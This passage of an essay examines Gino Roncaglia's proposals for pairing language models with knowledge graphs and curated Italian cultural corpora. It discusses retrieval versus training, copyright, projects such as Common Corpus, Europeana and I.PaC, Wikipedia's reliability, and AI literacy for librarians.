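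Other systems fall between the two. Pastor-Sánchez describes methods that restrict a model's reasoning to paths that exist in the graph. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses Wikidata to help rank several answers a model has already proposed. In *UltRAG*, by Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues (2026), a language model writes the query, a neural network runs it in place of a conventional database engine, and a language model arbitrates. They report the best results so far on standard tests, and the system can work with graphs of 116 million entities. However, unlike an exact query, a neural network does not guarantee that every result matches a stored statement.

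Roncaglia's word "collaboration" covers all of these arrangements. The difference matters most for the ninth thesis, because rules can catch at least some of the bad entries a model drafts, but a lookup cannot check those entries.

### Ridi's oases

Even a reliable graph covers only a limited area, like one of the "small oases" of better data that Riccardo Ridi describes. According to Turbanti, Ridi distinguishes three versions of the semantic web. In the weak version, the web has always been semantic, for both people and machines. The intermediate version consists of the shared formats that make data easier for machines to use, and these formats have produced the oases. The strong version is the single global space that Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, first imagined. Ridi prefers to speak of one web that gradually becomes more semantic, with no end point.

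Technical evidence supports his view that the oases have not merged. In *Agentic SPARQL*, Dobriy, Bauer and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model to write a query listing Berners-Lee's publications in DBLP, a computer science bibliography whose identifiers also appear in Wikidata. The model got both DBLP's query address and its data structure wrong. A correct query might also have failed, since Wikidata and DBpedia tend to block queries that reach into other databases, to avoid overloading their servers. According to Pastor-Sánchez, Wikidata itself is now split for querying into a main graph and a scholarly one.

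Roncaglia's proposal can work without the strong version. A library or archive can connect a model to its own well-kept data. A model might also link separate curated databases without merging them, by translating one question into the terms of each. Dobriy and colleagues built a tool for this. It lets a model find databases, read descriptions of their contents and send each one its part of the query.

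Translation would leave the disagreements about categories unresolved. If one archive counts Bakunin as a participant in the 1874 rising and another counts only those who marched, a model can query both correctly and still add together counts that measure different things.

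## What people and institutions are asked to do

Historians and archivists must decide whether Bakunin counts as a participant in the 1874 rising, and much of Roncaglia's recent work concerns what people in such jobs should do. On 24 February 2025 he addressed the Culture Committee of Italy's Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. His slides, *Digitale e cultura* (Roncaglia, 2025), cover digitisation, AI and education. His paper, *Ecosistema digitale*, grew out of lectures in a training programme and discusses in more detail who should control the material that models learn from.

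### Good text for language, good text for facts

Roncaglia told the deputies that generative AI can learn to use language without high-quality text, but that it has an enormous need for it to give answers that are correct, complete, representative and well grounded in sources.

The point about language fits the way training works. Millions of pages share the same grammar, so correct sentences far outnumber any one writer's mistakes. A fact may appear on only a handful of pages. If three pages give Albert Ducrocq's year of birth and two of them wrongly say 1912 instead of 1921, a model can learn good Italian from all three and the wrong year from two. The distinction between learning language and learning facts is less sharp for dialects or sixteenth-century Italian, because archives hold much of the surviving text and a model could learn spellings that nobody ever used from bad scans.

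Answers "grounded in sources" are harder to get from training. Good sources in the training corpus make a true answer more likely, but the model still needs retrieval to cite the page that supports it.

### Correcting a corpus and correcting a collection

Suppose the town archive in the river port example discovers that a clerk misdated the minutes and the port really closed in 1958. By then, twenty local history websites have copied the wrong year. If a retrieval system searches the archive's collection, an archivist can correct one record, and the next answer can give the right year and cite the minutes. In a training corpus, the corrected minutes would be one document among twenty others that give the wrong year. The developers would have to remove those copies or give them less weight, then train the model again. The archivist could check whether this worked only by asking the model questions,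 since no single number in the network holds the year.

But a training corpus affects what a model says even when it isn't connected to an archive, and also how it reads the passages a search returns. A model trained on very little Italian administrative prose might misread the minutes even with the right page in its prompt, and correcting the archive's records would not fix that.

Descriptions are also easier to lose in training than in retrieval. The Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the emperor hands the pope authority over the western empire, is a medieval forgery. A retrieval system can give the model the text along with the archive's note about the forgery. A training corpus may contain only the text unless its developers keep the note attached.

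### What to digitise

Roncaglia argues that the needs of language model training should influence what a country digitises, and that this will sometimes lead to different choices from those archivists and bibliographers would make by their own criteria. He considers primary sources essential but wants Italian research treated as seriously, because it is too often scattered and digitisation plans tend to overlook it. He also wants universities to preserve, digitise and reuse their teaching materials and their work for the wider public.

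Research matters so much here because a corpus that included the Donation but none of the scholarship exposing it would supply the forged decree without the correction. Teaching materials are useful because they explain a subject at length in current Italian, but they are less carefully checked than published research, and Roncaglia does not say how to select them.

Copyright is the main obstacle. In the EU it generally lasts seventy years after the author's death, so in 2026 the works of authors who died in 1955 or earlier are free to use. A corpus limited to the public domain would leave out most postwar Italian scholarship, which is much of what Roncaglia wants to add. Roncaglia recognises that someone must work out what agreements to make with rights holders. Four months later, the same committee heard the Italian publishers' association on two resolutions about copyright and new technologies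 (Associazione Italiana Editori's *Risoluzioni sulla tutela del diritto d'autore*, 2025).

Another problem is that libraries may never receive newer research. Elda Merenda of Rome's national library raised this at the 2023 congress of AIB, the Italian Library Association. Italian law provides for publishers to deposit digital works, but this was still voluntary because the government had not issued the necessary regulation. Merenda argued that a permanent deposit service would create a large archive of authoritative and authentic data for AI. Such a service would probably do more for Roncaglia's aims than another round of scanning, since it would capture research as it is published.

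Roncaglia calls the adequate representation of Italy's culture in training corpora a priority that is "also geopolitical". He does not explain why on the slide, but one clear worry is that a model trained mostly on English-language pages about Italian unification will tend to give Italian pupils a foreign account of it. If representation is the goal, Italy should give its material to every developer, including American and Chinese companies, because Italians use their models too. But this would conflict with using the same material as bargaining power, which would require Italy to hold some of it back.

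### The certified "cultural corpus"

Roncaglia takes up this choice in the written paper, but only as a series of questions:

- What criteria should govern the use of a country's cultural heritage in training?
- Should the material be open to everyone, or should there be limits, and which ones?
- Who should supervise its use?
- Is it desirable, and possible, to create an authoritative, certified "cultural corpus", available only in return for explicit guarantees about its use?
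- Should it have sub-corpora, or grow out of joining them together, and which ones?

Roncaglia does not answer these questions. He says that most of this work remains to be done, that it needs European coordination, and that the EU's AI Act of 2024 offers at most a few hints. He clearly thinks the idea of a certified corpus deserves attention, but he does not propose one.

Certifying a document can mean confirming that it is what its label says, with the right author, date and edition and an accurate transcription, or confirming that what it says is true. Libraries and archives have long experience with the first kind of certification. The second would exclude forgeries such as the Donation of Constantine, along with a large part of the historical record, and would require institutions to take an official position on every scholarly dispute. Institutions should therefore certify the origins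 of the documents in a cultural corpus and keep the ones whose claims are disputed.

Guarantees are harder to enforce for training than for retrieval. An archive can cut off a retrieval system that breaks its terms, but it cannot remove a book from a model already trained on it. Any conditions on training would therefore have to come before access and cover things an outsider can check, such as whether the developer publishes a list of its sources.

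Roncaglia notes that a good corpus costs far more than text collected automatically and indiscriminately from the web, but he gives no figures and does not say who should pay. Indiscriminate collection is also becoming less attractive. *Common Corpus* (2025), which presents a large open collection for training models, cites an analysis of C4, a widely used set of web pages. The analysis found that in a single year restrictions had come to cover 5% of C4's tokens, disproportionately from the best-maintained and most important sources.

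### Projects that begin to answer him

Common Corpus offers one answer to the questions about access and sub-corpora. It uses openly licensed and public domain material, and its first release contained more than two trillion tokens. According to TagTeam's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global*, it has separate parts for culture, government, science, the web and computer code. Many of the cultural texts date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries or earlier. They are valuable for studying history, but a model that relied on them for its picture of women or colonised peoples would learn the prejudices of the time.

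The European Books Data Commons comes closer to a shared European corpus. Open Future, an organisation that campaigns for open access to knowledge, published an outline of it in November 2025 (Open Future, 2025) and a feasibility study in July 2026 (Open Future, 2026). The Commons, which is still a proposal, would offer AI developers and researchers the full text of millions of public domain books that European libraries have already digitised. One reason for it is that Google scanned many of these books under agreements with exclusivity clauses, which, according to *Demonopolizing the European Public Domain*, give the company privileged access to large parts of Europe's public domain. Small developers can therefore lack access to books that are out of copyright.

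Italy is building something more distributed. *I.PaC Guida all'adesione* (Cerullo and Negri, 2026) explains that the culture ministry's digital system, Ecomic, includes a platform called I.PaC, whose knowledge graph links the descriptions each institution contributes to the holdings of the others. The platform also partly answers Roncaglia's question about limits. *Connettere patrimoni, costruire futuri* (Tripodi, 2026) reports that I.PaC has four protection profiles: Standard, Restricted, HighQuality and Protected. The state's sound and audiovisual institute needed them because most of its holdings are in copyright and people can hear or watch them in full only on site.

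A second platform, DPaaS, turns heritage data into datasets and other products. The body that commissions a product sets its licence and access conditions (Ecomic, 2026), while Ecomic's *DPaaS* (2026) promises that any institution in the system can reuse whatever appears in the catalogue. The institutions that know the material are therefore largely responsible for supervising it. This seems better than having a single certifying office, though access rules do not ensure that a file is good training material.

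In December 2025 the ministry also agreed to supply the common European data space for cultural heritage, which the Europeana Foundation runs, with ten million records by the end of 2026. In the Ministero della Cultura's *Stati generali del Digitale nella Cultura* (2025), Europeana's director, Harry Verwayen, lists training AI systems among the possible uses.

Ten million records contain relatively little text, because a record is mainly a description of an object. At 200 tokens each, they would total two billion tokens, or 0.1% of the first release of Common Corpus. A million books of 100,000 tokens each would total 100 billion, or 5%. The records would be much more useful for looking things up when a model answers a question than for teaching it about Italy, which requires the books.

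Italy has a developer that could use them, Sapienza University in Rome. According to Tripodi, its language model, Minerva, is the first that a public university has created and trained from scratch in Italian, and maintaining it will require cooperation with private companies. Roncaglia chaired a session on partnerships between cultural institutions and technology companies at the conference where Minerva's lead researcher presented the model.

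None of these projects has removed the legal uncertainty. Open Future's *Publishing Cultural Heritage Data in the Age of AI* (2025) finds broad support among heritage professionals for making publicly funded data as open as possible, but warns that privacy concerns, rights management and opt-outs could restrict access, sometimes even to public domain works. In Italy, reproductions of heritage objects come under both private law and a heritage code based on public ownership, and the two are not always consistent (Docs Italia, 2022). For example, a museum can still control how others use a photograph of a painting that has been out of copyright for centuries.

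### Volunteers, institutions and authority

Someone still has to judge which sources deserve trust. According to Turbanti, Roncaglia bases his good opinion of Wikipedia's reliability on a comparison published in the journal *Nature* in 2005. Expert reviewers examined more than forty entries in both Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and Roncaglia concludes that the quality was almost the same.

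That is slightly generous. Across 42 entries, *Nature* counted 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per entry. The reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. Britannica disputed the method and results in 2006, and *Nature* stood by them. The comparison shows that volunteers could come surprisingly close to a professional encyclopedia. But it covered only scientific subjects in English, so it is weak evidence of how well Italian volunteers write about Italian history, and both encyclopedias have changed a great deal in two decades.

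Turbanti adds that Wikipedia can contain much worse errors than a traditional encyclopedia, although constant revision often corrects them. The volunteers' work is therefore better suited to retrieval than to training, because a system that consults the live article gets the latest corrections, while a training corpus keeps any errors or vandalism present when the article was copied.

Roncaglia also concedes that Wikipedia has gender and cultural biases and attracts commercial and political interests. Turbanti points out that the same biases occur in training corpora. Institutions are no safer from these problems. In 1932 the *Enciclopedia Italiana*, the country's most prestigious reference work, published an entry on fascism signed by Mussolini. An office certifying authoritative Italian sources that year would almost certainly have included it.

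The entry still belongs in a cultural corpus, with its author and date attached and later scholarship beside it. Dividing the corpus among many institutions would make it harder for one government to decide what counts as Italian culture. An open revision history like Wikipedia's would also help, since outsiders could use it to challenge the curators' decisions.

### Librarians, schools and readers

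When Roncaglia spoke to AIB in November 2023, shortly after the book came out, he described the collaboration between the architect and the oracle as a possibility for libraries. He also told librarians that they would have to help teach AI literacy, the ability to use AI systems with an understanding of how they work and where they fail. By 2025 he was calling AI literacy perhaps the most important part of information literacy.

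Many of the skills Roncaglia asks for are older than AI. In the written paper, he says that judging a digital source still involves recognising where it comes from and whether it is authoritative, consistent, complete and precise. Readers also need to know how to search online and interpret metadata, and he regrets that people often treat using a library catalogue as a specialist skill. With AI, they also need to know when it makes sense to rely on a model. Roncaglia complains that many people believe models copy their answers from a kind of database. This belief makes people underrate what the systems can do, and it could also make them trust an answer too much, since an answer copied from a database would have a source.

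Roncaglia would start with school libraries, which he calls the best investment and wants to turn into the cultural hub of each school. Adults need teaching too, because most finished their education before language models existed. He suggests that they return to school voluntarily, with some incentive, perhaps for a day a week or a month a year. He admits the idea needs much more study. Even if it worked, it would take years, and people are already using the models.

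Librarians may not be ready either. Tammaro (2026), in *Nuove competenze per l'Intelligenza Artificiale*, compares the main lists of AI skills and gives librarians three tasks: teaching AI literacy, helping people judge whether information is reliable, and helping decide how institutions use AI. She finds a serious skills gap, especially in managing data and applying ethical principles in daily work, both of which librarians would need to do to look after a cultural corpus.

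Tammaro also calls the librarian an "arbiter of reality", which goes too far. Riccardo Ridi, speaking at the same 2023 congress as Roncaglia, warned that AI could conflict with librarians' commitment to neutrality and with readers' right to understand and change the search strategies used on their behalf. A librarian who follows Ridi would show the historian how the system found the 1957 minutes, what else it could have searched, and how to open the document itself.
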